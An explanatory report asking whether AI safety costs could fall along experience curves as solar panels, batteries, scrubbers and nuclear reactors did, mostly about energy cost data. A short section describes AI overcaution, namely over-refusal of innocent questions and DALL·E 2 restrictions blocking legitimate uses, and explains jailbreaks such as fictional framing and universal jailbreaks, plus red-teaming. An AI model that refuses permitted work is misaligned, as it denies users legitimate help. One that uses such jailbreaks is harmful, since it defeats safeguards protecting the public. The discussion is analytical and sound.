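# Whether AI safety gets cheaper the way solar panels and batteries did

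## What a cost curve measures and what AI safety would need to have one

An experience curve shows how the cost of one unit of a product changes as the total number ever made goes up. Aircraft engineers drew the earliest ones. Energy analysts later drew them for solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, and those curves helped shape energy policy. AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, takes money, time and computing power. It is an open question whether the amounts needed fall in the same regular way when companies deploy more AI, and whether anyone could tell.

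In energy, policymakers could treat a falling price as evidence that public support was working. The International Energy Agency's *Experience Curves for Energy Technology Policy* (2000) sets out the reasoning. Many clean technologies were still too expensive to sell without help, but governments could justify paying to deploy them because they expected prices to fall as producers and users gained experience. An experience curve let governments estimate how much deployment a technology would need before it could compete, and how much supporting it until then would cost. Anyone who wants to fund or mandate AI safety measures also needs to know whether the money is buying progress, but it is not obvious which price they should watch.

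### Wright's law

The regularity behind these curves takes its name from Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer who began studying aircraft costs in 1922 and published the results in 1936. Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a US Air Force thesis, summarises the finding: the average labour cost of an aircraft fell by a constant proportion each time the number built doubled. Wright's average ran over every aircraft built so far. J. R. Crawford later found the same pattern in the cost of each successive aircraft, using production data from the Second World War, and it is Crawford's version that US defence cost analysts mostly use today, according to Ahern, Ritschel and colleagues (2025), in *Should a Production Rate Variable Be Included in Military Aircraft Learning Curves?* The algebra is the same either way. Most people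 who now speak of Wright's law mean the cost of the latest unit:

cost = B × (cumulative output)^(−w)

Here B is the cost of the first unit, and w sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling the output multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), wherever on the curve the doubling starts. The percentage fall per doubling is called the learning rate, and it equals 1 − 2^(−w). *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), a paper on choosing between technologies that follow such curves, uses the same definition.

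Suppose the learning rate is 20%, which corresponds to a w of about 0.32. One doubling of cumulative production leaves 80% of the original cost, two leave 64%, three leave 51%, and ten leave about 11%. But ten doublings multiply cumulative production by roughly a thousand, which is why young technologies get cheaper quickly and old ones very slowly. The IEA's solar data had a learning rate of 18%, so going from 1 megawatt of cumulative sales to 2 took 18% off the price, but at 100 megawatts the industry had to sell another 100 to get the same percentage reduction. For conventional coal plants, a single doubling might take about 1,000 gigawatts.

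Small differences in the learning rate compound over many doublings. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives a solar panel price of $106 per watt in 1976, when the world had installed 0.3 megawatts, and $0.38 in 2019, when it had installed about 579,000. Installed capacity had doubled nearly 21 times. The article puts the learning rate at 20%, an average from published studies, and a footnote calculates 19.3% from the 1976 and 2019 figures. But the footnote mistakenly uses a growth rate in place of the exponent w, and those figures imply a learning rate of about 24%. At 20%, the 2019 price would have been about a dollar per watt, more than twice the real price.

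### What a curve needs

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost records for 62 technologies, from beer to memory chips. They included only technologies that kept the same functional unit over the whole period and had both production figures and a price or cost for that unit for at least ten years without a gap. So a cost curve needs a unit of output that stays the same, a cost series for that unit, and a measure of accumulated experience.

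Solar panels meet all three requirements about as well as anything does. Their unit is the peak watt, the power a panel delivers under ideal sunlight as certification agencies define it. A peak watt is the same quantity for a 1976 panel and a 2019 panel, even though the panels are very different. The cost series is the inflation-adjusted price per watt, and experience is the total megawatts sold to date. The IEA fit its curve to these data, with a price of $32 per watt at the first megawatt and an exponent of 0.29. For the 340 megawatts sold by 1992, the curve gives $5.90 per watt, which was the price that year.

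Electricity buyers, though, care about the cost of a kilowatt-hour rather than a watt of capacity. A kilowatt-hour is also a constant unit, and analysts can calculate its cost by spreading a plant's lifetime costs over its lifetime output. The costs of capacity and electricity can fall at different rates. Between 2010 and 2024, the worldwide cost of installing solar fell 87% to $708 per kilowatt, while the cost of the electricity fell 90% to $44 per megawatt-hour, according to International Renewable Energy Agency figures reported in PV Tech's *Solar PV and storage cost declines drive rapid fall in ‘firm LCOE’*. The gap was much wider for wind. The price of Danish turbines per kilowatt fell only 4% per doubling between 1982 and 1997, but the IEA found considerably steeper curves for electricity from wind, because developers were also learning where to put turbines and how to maintain them.

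Cost curves began with aircraft, where the unit was less clear-cut. Some analysts counted labour hours per pound of airframe to allow for differences in aircraft size, but combat planes took more hours per pound than trainers. Colasuonno also notes that the weight left out certain equipment while the hours included the work of installing it, so the two figures did not cover the same parts of the aircraft. Even in the Nagy database the unit can change over time, as its compilers admit. A transistor on a modern chip performs quite differently from the separate component of decades earlier.

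A product can meet every requirement and still not get cheaper. The IEA reproduced a survey of 108 manufacturing cases in which costs fell by an average of 18% with each doubling of cumulative production, but at the far end of the range they rose by 7 or 8%. Our World in Data lists bicycles, fridges and coal plants among the many products that don't follow Wright's law.

A neat downward line also doesn't show what caused the fall. People often read Wright's law as proof of learning by doing, meaning cost reduction that comes from experience making or using a product, as distinct from research or larger plants. Nagy and colleagues tested it against rival formulas by going back to past dates and forecasting costs that they already knew. Wright's law came out best, but a formula in which cost depends only on time was close behind. This is because if cost falls at a steady rate m per year and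 cumulative output grows at a steady rate g, plotting cost against cumulative output gives a Wright curve with w = m/g, whatever made the cost fall. The same problem applies to AI, where use has grown so fast that almost any falling safety cost, even one that fell because chips got cheaper, will look like learning when plotted against use.

There is some evidence that experience causes part of the fall in prices. Our World in Data describes research by François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer on weapons production in the Second World War, when the war, rather than low prices, determined demand. Prices fell as production experience accumulated, and fell more slowly once demand shrank. Scale also matters. Ahern and colleagues compared two models on 68 US Air Force aircraft programmes, and adding the production rate to the usual curve cut its typical error by about 10% on average. The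 saving from a high production rate applies only to the current batch, while savings from learning are supposed to carry over to later ones.

### Language models and their safeguards

The AI systems in this report are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. Developers first train them to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining gives a model broad abilities but no particular tendency to be useful or careful, so it may continue a bomb-making manual as fluently as a cake recipe.

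Developers then train the model further to behave as they intend, which is called alignment training. In one common version, people write examples of good answers and the model learns to imitate them. People also compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers use its scores as a reward signal to train the language model to give answers that score well. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) described the aim as a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Those aims can conflict. A harmless model should refuse to help build a bomb, but a model that refuses too easily will also refuse a chemistry student's innocent question, which researchers call over-refusal.

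Refusals are one kind of safeguard, a measure that stops a deployed model from helping with serious misuse. Another is a filter, often a smaller AI model, that checks what users type and what the main model writes, and blocks dangerous material. A jailbreak is a way around safeguards, such as wrapping a request in a fictional story or putting it in code. Most jailbreaks work on a few requests, but a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biological weapons, which makes it more worrying. Companies pay people or run programs to attack their own safeguards and find weaknesses before others do, a practice known as red-teaming.

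### The alignment tax and its three forms

Researchers usually call the cost of all this the alignment tax. According to the essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and the researcher Paul Christiano made the term popular. A reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines it broadly as the extra cost of making AI aligned, compared with unaligned AI. The earliest work on that page's reading list, by Yudkowsky in 2017, was about added development time.

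Askell and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used the word "tax" more narrowly, for their worry that aligned models might perform worse than raw ones. They tested for this by giving models the same problems, including writing short computer programs, with and without an alignment measure. The measure was just a long prompt containing fourteen sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant.

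Most later measurements follow that before-and-after pattern. In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) complains that the term never had a mathematical definition and offers one. The definition assumes that a model represents safety and each of its capabilities as directions in an abstract space, and it defines the tax rate as the squared cosine of the angle between the safety direction and the capabilities. At a right angle, the tax is zero. At 60 degrees it is 0.25, and a developer who refuses to give up any capability can still get about 87% of the safety gain otherwise available. This is a cleaner quantity than a test score, but it describes the trade-off inside one model and doesn't express it in money.

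Splitting the tax into lost capability, added running cost, and the cost of research and delay makes it easier to compare with solar panels. (*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), by Jan Leike, a researcher then at OpenAI, divides it slightly differently, treating development expense and delay as separate taxes and running cost as a way of measuring lost performance.) None of the three parts rests on an agreed unit of safety, and each also has its own weakness.

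It is doubtful that lost capability can be tracked as a cost series, because a drop of three points on a mathematics test has no price and can't be compared with three points on a coding test, or on the harder test that researchers switch to once models have mastered the old one. Leike suggested measuring how much extra computing the aligned model would need to get its old score back. If it has to attempt every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of questions, the tax is 30% (Leike says 40%, which counts an attempt the model would have made anyway). This converts lost points into computing, which has a price, but it works only if extra computing can restore what the model lost. Sometimes it can't. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator whose cautious restrictions hindered some legitimate uses. Extra computing does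 little for a customer whose request the system blocks.

Running cost looks much more promising. A filter uses a measurable amount of computing, which engineers can express as a percentage of what the main model uses, and a company can count the requests it has screened. But the unit is in doubt, because a screened request measures work done, and the protection it provides can change overnight. If someone publishes a new jailbreak, the same filter screens the same number of requests at the same cost but stops fewer of the dangerous ones. Solar engineers never had this problem, because they measured capacity in watts, a unit no adversary can change.

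Developers can at least record research spending in dollars and delay in months. It is harder to decide what counts as experience. Wright counted aircraft, but a safety team could count models released, studies finished or years of staff time, and experience would double at different times under each measure. Wright's law also assumes, as Nagy and colleagues put it, that "knowledge accumulates without loss". Leike expected that more capable models would at some point outgrow the existing methods, particularly once they take on work that people struggle to evaluate, and some of the old experience would then stop counting. Much of the expense is also fixed, in that aligning a model ten times larger takes a similar amount of effort. If a company divides a fixed research bill by a growing number of users, its safety cost per user will fall every year even if its researchers learn nothing.

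## Why solar panels and batteries became cheap

Solar panels and batteries got far cheaper as the world made more of them, but learning by doing was only one of the reasons. Laboratory research, bigger factories, cheaper silicon and price wars also contributed, and researchers have since tried to work out how much each one mattered. An AI company's safety cost per user could similarly fall without its researchers learning anything.

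### The price records

At the end of 2025 a solar panel cost about 9 US cents per peak watt, according to PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026*. That is less than a thousandth of the 1976 price. Older studies mostly put the learning rate at about 20%, but recent estimates are higher. ITRPV (2026), the solar industry's technology roadmap, gives 26% based on prices from 1976 to 2025, and Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) gives 26.7%.

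TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025* notes that the roadmap's figure was 24.9% two editions earlier and 25.8% in the last one. An average over half a century would not normally move that much in two years, but prices collapsed in 2023 and 2024 because manufacturers had built too many factories and were undercutting one another. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* shows prices holding roughly steady from 2025 into early 2026. A learning rate calculated from prices rises when a glut pushes prices down, even if nobody has found a cheaper way to make a panel.

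The long price series, Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), also combines three sources: one academic compilation up to 2003, another up to 2009, and after that a price index for panels sold in Europe. The changes of source hardly affect the finding that prices fell a thousandfold, but they could affect whether the estimated learning rate is 20% or 26%.

Batteries have a shorter price record. The research firm BloombergNEF has surveyed the price of lithium-ion battery packs every year since 2010, and McKerracher, its head of clean transport, reported that it fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025. In the newest survey, published on 1 December 2026, the average rose 5% to $117. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives the 2025 price as $111 rather than $108, presumably because BloombergNEF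 restates old prices in current dollars. After inflation, packs were still 92% cheaper than in 2010.

It was only the second rise in the series. The first came in 2022, when the average went up 7% to $151, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Lithium battery pack prices go up for first time*. In 2020, BloombergNEF had predicted $101 by 2023.

Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) attributes that year's price increase to strong demand for grid storage, more expensive materials, new Chinese tax policies and American tariffs. Prices rose 23% for stationary storage packs but only 2% for electric car packs. North American buyers paid 16% more than the year before, while European buyers paid 4% less. The survey price includes transport and tariffs, as Kothari points out in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, so a change in trade policy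 can shift the price curve without any change in manufacturing.

The same caution applies to the years when prices fell. Chinese battery packs got 13% cheaper in 2025, which McKerracher attributed to cheaper inputs, overcapacity, fierce competition and a shift towards lithium iron phosphate, a less expensive chemistry. That shift lowers the average price per kilowatt-hour even if the price of each chemistry stays the same.

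Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's research on battery supply chains, told Kothari that such things can move prices in the short run but typically don't change their direction over five or ten years. That seems reasonable, given that prices fell 92%. But price data alone can't separate the causes of a long decline.

### A cost equation for a solar panel

The most careful attempt to separate them is by Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*. They worked with manufacturing costs instead of prices, because prices include a mark-up that depends on competition. In 2015 dollars, a panel cost $29.07 per watt to make in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012. They then wrote an equation that produces those costs from things engineers can measure. In simplified form it is:

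cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (watts per panel × yield)

Yield is the share of production good enough to sell. A panel's watts depend on its area and its efficiency, which is the fraction of sunlight it turns into electricity. Silicon cost depends on the price of purified silicon and how much each panel uses. Manufacturers cut silicon into thin slices called wafers, which become the solar cells, so they can save silicon by making the wafers thinner or wasting less during cutting. The cost of other materials, such as glass and metal paste, rises in proportion to the panel's area.

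Factory costs cover labour, electricity, maintenance and the wear on plant and equipment. Under the equation's assumptions, these costs per panel are proportional to plant size raised to the power −0.27, so doubling the size of the plant cuts them by about 17%. Larger wafers also reduce factory costs per watt, because a factory can handle a large wafer for about the same cost as a small one and get more watts from it. They don't save on materials, since a bigger wafer needs proportionately more silicon and glass.

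Between 1980 and 2012, solar panel efficiency rose from 8% to 15.2%, wafer thickness fell from 500 micrometres to 180, and a typical factory's annual output grew from 1 megawatt of panels to 1,000.

How much each improvement contributed to the fall in cost is hard to determine because the effects multiply. Suppose a panel's efficiency doubles and the cost of everything in it halves. Either change alone would cut the cost per watt by 50%, but together they cut it by 75%, and there is no obvious way to divide the 75% between them.

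Kavlak and colleagues got around this with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. They split the cost into silicon, other materials and factory costs, and gave each component a representative value for the period, equal to its fall in dollars divided by the fall in its natural logarithm. To calculate a variable's contribution, they multiplied each component's representative value by the logarithm of the factor by which the variable changed that component, then added the three results. This choice of representative value makes the contributions sum exactly to the total fall in cost.

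Higher efficiency, for example, accounted for about $6 per watt, or 24%, of the total cost fall of $24.99 between 1980 and 2001. It reduces the cost per watt of silicon, other materials and the factory, since the same panel delivers more watts. Silicon cost fell from $10.88 per watt to $0.56, which gives a representative value of $3.48. The same calculation gives about $3.91 for other materials and $4.94 for factory costs. Efficiency rose from 8% to 13%, a factor of about 1.6, whose natural logarithm is 0.49. Multiplying that by the sum of the three values gives about $6.

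The results for every variable are below. The last column gives the broader cause to which the study assigned each one.

| What changed | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 | Broader cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% | Research |
| Cost of other materials | 22% | 14% | 21% | Half research, half scale |
| Silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% | Other industries until 2001, then scale |
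| Silicon used | 15% | 8% | 14% | Research |
| Wafer area | 11% | 16% | 11% | Research |
| Plant size | 8% | 36% | 11% | Scale |
| Yield | 7% | 7% | 7% | Learning by doing |
| Factory costs at a fixed plant size | −5% | 4% | −4% | Unassigned |
| Total fall per watt | $24.99 | $3.00 | $27.99 | |

Before 2001, no single improvement dominated the fall in solar panel costs. Trancik suggested in MIT's *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power* (2018) that this helps explain why the decline was so steady, because an industry with many ways to cut costs is less likely to exhaust them all at once. After 2001, factory size contributed more than twice as much to the decline as any other factor.

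The column for the whole period closely resembles the column for the first period because the shares are calculated from the fall in dollars, and 89% of that fall had happened by 2001. The overall shares therefore mostly describe the 1980s and 1990s, even though the cost of a panel fell by nearly three-quarters in the second period.

### Research, scale and learning by doing

To link the engineering variables to broader causes, Kavlak and colleagues had to define each cause. They classed an improvement as research if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning by doing if it came in small steps from repeated, routine manufacturing. They counted larger plants, bulk purchases of materials, and growth among suppliers as economies of scale.

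By these definitions, public and private research together account for 59% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012, scale for 22% and learning by doing for 7%. Adding up the table for each period shows that research's share fell from 61% before 2001 to 43% after, while scale's share rose from 19% to 47% and learning by doing stayed at 7%.

That 7% is much smaller than most people would guess from the name "learning curve". It comes only from the yield row of the table, because yield is the only variable the study assigned to learning by doing, which seems too strict. Some of the savings in silicon probably came from factory workers getting better at sawing it, and the study acknowledges that practice may have helped there and with larger wafers. If half of the savings from wafer area and silicon use came from practice, learning by doing accounts for about 20% of the total. But it did not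 overtake research in any of the alternative assignments the study tried.

There was also little room left to improve yield, which had reached 95% by 2012. Eliminating all remaining defects would cut costs by only another 5%. Learning by doing, in this narrow sense, had nearly reached its limit before most of the world's solar panels were made.

Another part of the decline came from outside the solar industry. Until the mid-2000s, panel makers mostly used wafers that computer chip makers had rejected, and they benefited from what the chip industry had learned about growing and slicing silicon crystals. The study attributes up to 23% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012 to other industries. A chart of panel cost against panels made doesn't separate those savings from the solar industry's own.

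Deployment still mattered, because a growing market gives companies more practice and a reason to build larger plants and pay for their own research. Kavlak and colleagues estimated that policies to expand the market, such as subsidies and guaranteed prices for solar electricity, accounted for about 60% of the fall in cost. To get this figure, they added the contributions of scale, learning by doing and half of research, because private and public research budgets were of similar size. If private research achieved nothing, which they think unlikely, the policies' share drops to about a third.

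In the MIT article, Trancik said that researchers could now quantify how much such policies had driven improvement. The 60% is a rough figure, though, and it assumes that policy was responsible for all of the scale, practice and private research, as though no market would have grown without support. The cost equation can't test that assumption. Gregory Nemet, a professor of public affairs at the University of Wisconsin who wasn't involved in the study, agreed that demand was important and named Japan, Germany, Spain, California and China as the places whose policies created it. His account is plausible, but it isn't derived from the equation.

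### How much the answer depends on the model

Nemet's 2006 paper, *Beyond the learning curve*, is a useful check because its breakdown also covers 1980 to 2001. Nemet, too, found that learning by doing played only a limited role. Kavlak and colleagues show that almost all his other estimates differ widely from theirs. He attributed 46% of the fall in cost to plant size, compared with their 8%, but only 3% to silicon use, compared with their 15%, and 3% to wafer area, compared with their 11%.

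Most of the disagreement comes from how each study set up its equation. Nemet let every cost fall as plants grew. Kavlak and colleagues applied the effect only to factory costs, reasoning that a bigger plant doesn't need less glass per panel, but they made the effect stronger there. Nemet also left out materials other than silicon, which turned out to matter nearly as much as silicon. The later equation is more realistic on both points, but both models are sensible, and their estimates of the role of factory size still differ by a factor of nearly six for the same product over the same two decades.

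The data from the early years are also thin. The 1980 cost of $29.07 is the average of two estimates, $22 and $36, and the 2001 cost comes from a single source. The exponent of 0.27 for plant size is the middle of a range from 0.14 to 0.41, which came from comparing a 10-megawatt plant with a 100-megawatt plant that nobody had yet built. The broad pattern held when the study's inputs were varied, so the ranking of causes is more reliable than the percentages.

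A cost equation is also a poor guide to how far costs will keep falling. Kavlak and colleagues modeled a scenario in which most variables improved by 25%, yield reached 100% and plants became ten times larger. Cost fell to 44% of its 2012 level, or roughly 48 cents a watt. They offered this as an illustration, not a forecast, but panels were selling for about 9 cents a watt by the end of 2025. Even allowing for the glut, the industry found much more to improve than the scenario assumed.

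Batteries became cheap for similar reasons. Ziegler, Song and Trancik applied the same approach to lithium-ion cells in 2021 and attributed most of the cost decline to research, chiefly in chemistry and materials, followed by economies of scale. In 2025, members of the same MIT group returned to solar power and traced individual innovations in the panels and in installation methods, such as online permits. Many had come from other industries, as the silicon wafers had.

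### Whether deployment caused the fall

These breakdowns need detailed engineering data, which isn't available for most products. Policymakers usually have only the curve, so it matters how much they can learn from it alone.

The economist William Nordhaus argued in *The Perils of the Learning Model* that learning rates estimated in the usual way tend to be too high. For example, suppose that cumulative output doubles every three years, that learning cuts the cost by 10% with each doubling, and that unrelated progress, such as cheaper materials from another industry, cuts it by 5% a year. After three years the cost is 0.90 × 0.95³, or 77% of what it was. An analyst who plots cost against cumulative output will find a learning rate of 23%, more than twice the true rate.

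Other combinations of learning and unrelated progress would have produced the same line. A true learning rate of 23% with no unrelated progress fits it perfectly, and so does no learning with unrelated progress of 8.3% a year. More data won't show which combination is right as long as output and cost both keep changing at a steady pace.

The difference can cost a government money if it acts on the curve. Suppose it pays for enough extra deployment to fit two doublings into those three years. If the whole 23% was learning, the cost falls to 60% of its starting level. In the mixed case, it falls to 69%. If there was no learning, it falls to 77%, as it would have without the extra spending, which buys more of the product but doesn't lower its price.

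Causation can also run the other way, because people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. If a discovery in a university laboratory lowers the price of panels, sales rise, and so does cumulative output. On a chart, this is hard to tell apart from experience lowering the cost.

The steady growth that causes this problem is normal. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially for almost all of the 62 technologies in their database, and that Wright's law forecast costs only slightly better than a plain time trend. They also calculated what each technology's Wright exponent would be if it were just the rate of cost decline divided by the rate of output growth, and the results closely matched the exponents they had measured directly. To forecast the price of solar electricity, they used the time trend, which does not include production.

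They did find some sign that experience matters. One formula made cost depend only on the current year's output, as it would if scale explained everything. It did worse at short-range forecasts than formulas using cumulative output, so past production seems to help predict costs in a way that current production alone doesn't. But the scale formula wasn't much worse, and few of the technologies had ever seen a large drop in annual output, which would have tested it better.

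Nordhaus had proposed a formula with one term for time and another for cumulative output. Nagy and colleagues tried that too. It fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors when they used it to predict, so they dropped it from the comparison. Time and cumulative output had nearly always moved together, so the data contained almost no information about their separate effects.

The wartime weapons data are more useful because output changed sharply for a reason other than price. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to experience. The rest followed a trend over time that production volume didn't explain.

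This is probably the best evidence that buying more of something makes it cheaper, though it suggests the effect is about half as big as a simple curve would imply. The result may not fully carry over to other products. Wartime factories hired many new workers to assemble complicated machines, so those workers had a lot to learn on the job, whereas modern solar plants are mostly automated. The half attributed to experience may also have come partly from the factories growing as orders came in, rather than entirely from practice.

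The evidence that deployment lowered the cost of solar panels is fairly strong. It comes from the engineering breakdown, the history of subsidies and the wartime comparison, and the smooth line on the chart adds very little.

To show that its safety filter was getting cheaper through use, a company would need the same kind of breakdown. It could start with the cost of screening a request, which is the amount of computing the filter uses times the price of that computing. Cheaper chips would lower the price anyway, so the company would have to look at the amount of computing. It would then have to find out whether its engineers had reduced that amount because of what they learned from real users, or would have done so in the laboratory without them.

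## Whether protective equipment gets cheaper, from scrubbers to reactors

Solar panels and batteries found buyers once they were cheap enough, because people want electricity whether or not they care about pollution. But an AI model's customers get little from its safeguards. Pollution control has the same problem. It makes nothing of economic value in itself, as Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) point out in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, so its whole market depends on government. If pollution-control equipment still got cheaper with experience, AI safeguards might too.

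The best cost records are for two kinds of equipment at coal-fired power plants. Scrubbers remove sulphur dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs and causes acid rain, usually by washing the exhaust with limestone and water. Catalytic systems remove nitrogen oxides, which also cause acid rain, by adding ammonia to the exhaust and passing the mixture over a catalyst.

### The curves for scrubbers and catalysts

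A scrubber's cost depends on the size of the plant, the sulphur in the coal and how much of it the scrubber has to remove, so comparing bills from different years would reveal little about the technology. *Experience curves for power plant emission control technologies* (Rubin, Yeh and colleagues, 2004) instead compares the cost of the same job at different dates, which is called a constant-quality comparison. The job is to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide from a new 500-megawatt plant burning coal with 3.5% sulphur.

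The costs came from design studies that two American organisations, the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Electric Power Research Institute, had repeated over the years using nearly the same assumptions. Rubin and colleagues used a computer model to correct for the remaining differences. They measured experience by the total capacity of plants with scrubbers worldwide, because suppliers in different countries used one another's innovations. They used the same method for catalytic systems, based on a plant that removed 80% of its nitrogen oxides.

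The cost of building scrubbers fell 11% with each doubling of capacity, and the cost of catalytic systems fell 12%. A companion paper, *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis* (2004), gives starting costs of $254 per kilowatt for scrubbers in 1976 and $105 for catalytic systems in 1983, both in 1997 dollars. The cost of scrubbers halved over about twenty years. Halving a cost takes six doublings of capacity at an 11% learning rate, compared with about three at solar's 20%.

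The same four researchers revised the catalytic estimates a year later in *Technology Innovations and Experience Curves for Nitrogen Oxides Control Technologies*. The table includes both versions and estimates of running costs.

| Cost | Learning rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Building a scrubber | 11% | Repeated design studies |
| Running a scrubber | 17% | Records from 88 US plants |
| Running a scrubber | 22% | Projections in design studies |
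| Building a catalytic system | 12%, revised to 14% | Repeated design studies |
| Running a catalytic system | 28%, revised to 42% | Projections in design studies |

The last row is the least reliable. Replacing the catalyst is the main running cost, and in the early 1980s analysts usually assumed that it would last a year. Manufacturers wouldn't guarantee it for longer, and no American coal plant had yet tried one. By 1997 analysts expected about nine years. Part of that increase came from better catalysts and part from correcting an overly cautious first estimate, but the learning rate includes both as progress. The fall in the catalyst's price, from $830 per cubic foot in 1987 to $220 in 2000, is more reliable. Yeh and colleagues found that the prices of the metals in the catalyst didn't explain it.

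The 17% figure for running scrubbers is better evidence of learning by doing, because it comes from plants that had operated them for at least twelve years. Early scrubbers corroded and clogged, sometimes within days, and workers cleared the blockages with shovels, jackhammers and dynamite. In the late 1970s, power companies typically had the boiler crew run the scrubber. By the 1980s they were hiring chemical engineers or training specialist operators, and Taylor and colleagues attribute part of the saving to these changes. Experience and calendar time still rose together, but in this case there is a record of what the workers learned.

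Experience curves are a worse guide to the first years of a technology. The scrubber data start in 1976, after American power companies had struggled with the equipment for several years. In *Uncertainties in Technology Experience Curves for Energy-Economic Models*, a review of the method, Yeh and Rubin (2011) warn that the early costs of power plant controls depart substantially from a steady percentage decline. Costs can even rise at first, when a design turns out to need sturdier materials and more maintenance than expected.

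Catalytic systems got cheaper slowly at first and faster later. American engineers worried that high-sulphur coal would damage the catalyst, so they specified cautious, expensive designs until experience abroad, and then in the United States, showed that cheaper ones worked. A learning rate estimated from the first few years would have been too low.

### Where the demand came from

London power stations were using scrubbers by 1926, and the US government funded research on controlling sulphur dioxide from 1955. Even so, American power plants had only three commercial scrubbers in 1971. That changed because Congress required national air quality standards in 1970 and a 1979 rule made new coal plants remove 70 to 90% of their sulphur dioxide, which in practice meant installing a scrubber.

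Inventors responded much more to laws than to public research spending. Taylor and colleagues counted at most four relevant US patents a year before 1970 and at least 76 a year afterwards. In their broadest set of patents, the timing of new and expected laws explained 39% of the variation from year to year, compared with 4% for public research spending. The comparison favours the laws somewhat, because the researchers had to judge when inventors were likely to be responding to each law. But the jump after 1970 is too large to be explained by those judgements.

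Nitrogen oxides provide a better test because countries adopted strict rules at different times. Japanese inventors were unusually active in catalytic and similar controls in the mid-to-late 1970s, and German inventors in the mid-to-late 1980s, as their governments tightened limits. American inventors showed no such surge. The United States didn't have limits strict enough to require this equipment until the 1990s, when its power companies could buy mature technology from Japanese and German firms. Yeh and colleagues say they can't prove causation from this, but a general advance in chemistry would not explain why the surges came at different times in different countries.

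The strictness of a rule also affected what people invented. Some companies had been working on cleaning coal before burning it, which removes less than 30% of the sulphur. After the 1979 rule made coal cleaning insufficient for new plants, patents for it fell steeply.

Regulation can create a market for equipment that nobody would otherwise buy, and the equipment can then get cheaper at an ordinary rate. Rubin and colleagues cite reviews of energy technologies in which learning rates ran from −14% to 34%, with a median of 16%. The rates for building scrubbers and catalytic systems are a little below the median. A negative rate means costs rose with experience, and published averages can hide such cases. Yeh and Rubin describe a survey of 100 studies with learning rates of 6 to 40%, which left out studies in which prices rose.

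### Reactors that cost more with experience

Nuclear reactors are the best-known case of rising costs. They generate electricity, so they aren't purely protective equipment, but much of the work of building one goes into preventing or containing accidents.

The cost of building nuclear reactors rose in France even though the state made decisions centrally, reactor designs were highly standardised, regulation was stable and construction was fairly quick. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) describes the programme as a case of "negative learning by doing" and reports that reactors completed after 1990 cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as those of 1974, after adjusting for inflation.

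*Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* found that earlier studies had overestimated the rise in French reactor construction costs. It used figures from France's national audit office that became public in 2012. Bigger reactors cost more, but there was evidence of learning among reactors of the same size and type. This suggests that French builders got better at building each model, then lost some of the benefit when they moved to a larger one.

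American costs rose much faster. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, calculated a learning rate of −115% from 107 plants, excluding finance costs, which means that each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity multiplied the cost of a new plant by about 2.15. Costs also rose within each of the four standard designs that Americans had built in quantity, and in three of the four the first plant was the cheapest.

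To find out why, they broke down the cost of one common type of plant into 61 items. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering offices, site supervisors and temporary buildings, rather than from the materials, equipment and labour that went into the plant itself. According to the government database behind these figures, the causes were rapid growth in safety rules, designs that kept changing to meet them, work that crews had to redo, and low morale.

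The most detailed part of the study covers the containment building, an airtight shell of steel and concrete that keeps radioactive material in if the reactor fails. It is a safeguard in the plainest sense. The direct cost of building one more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the increase roughly as follows:

- 30% came from changes in design and other results of research and development.
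- 30% came from safety measures that interfered with work on site, such as inspections and quality checks.
- The remaining 40% came from other declines in performance on site, including poor management and shortages of tools and materials.

Much of the trouble on site raised costs by lowering labour productivity, so falling productivity isn't a separate item on this list. From 1976 to 1987 the design of the containment building stayed the same, but the amount of steel workers installed per hour fell by 40% and the amount of concrete by 50%. Productivity also fell across American construction as a whole, but it fell five to six times as fast in nuclear construction. Interviews with workers found that they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they were waiting for materials or tools, or other crews were in the way. At two recent projects, concrete work went eight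 to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed.

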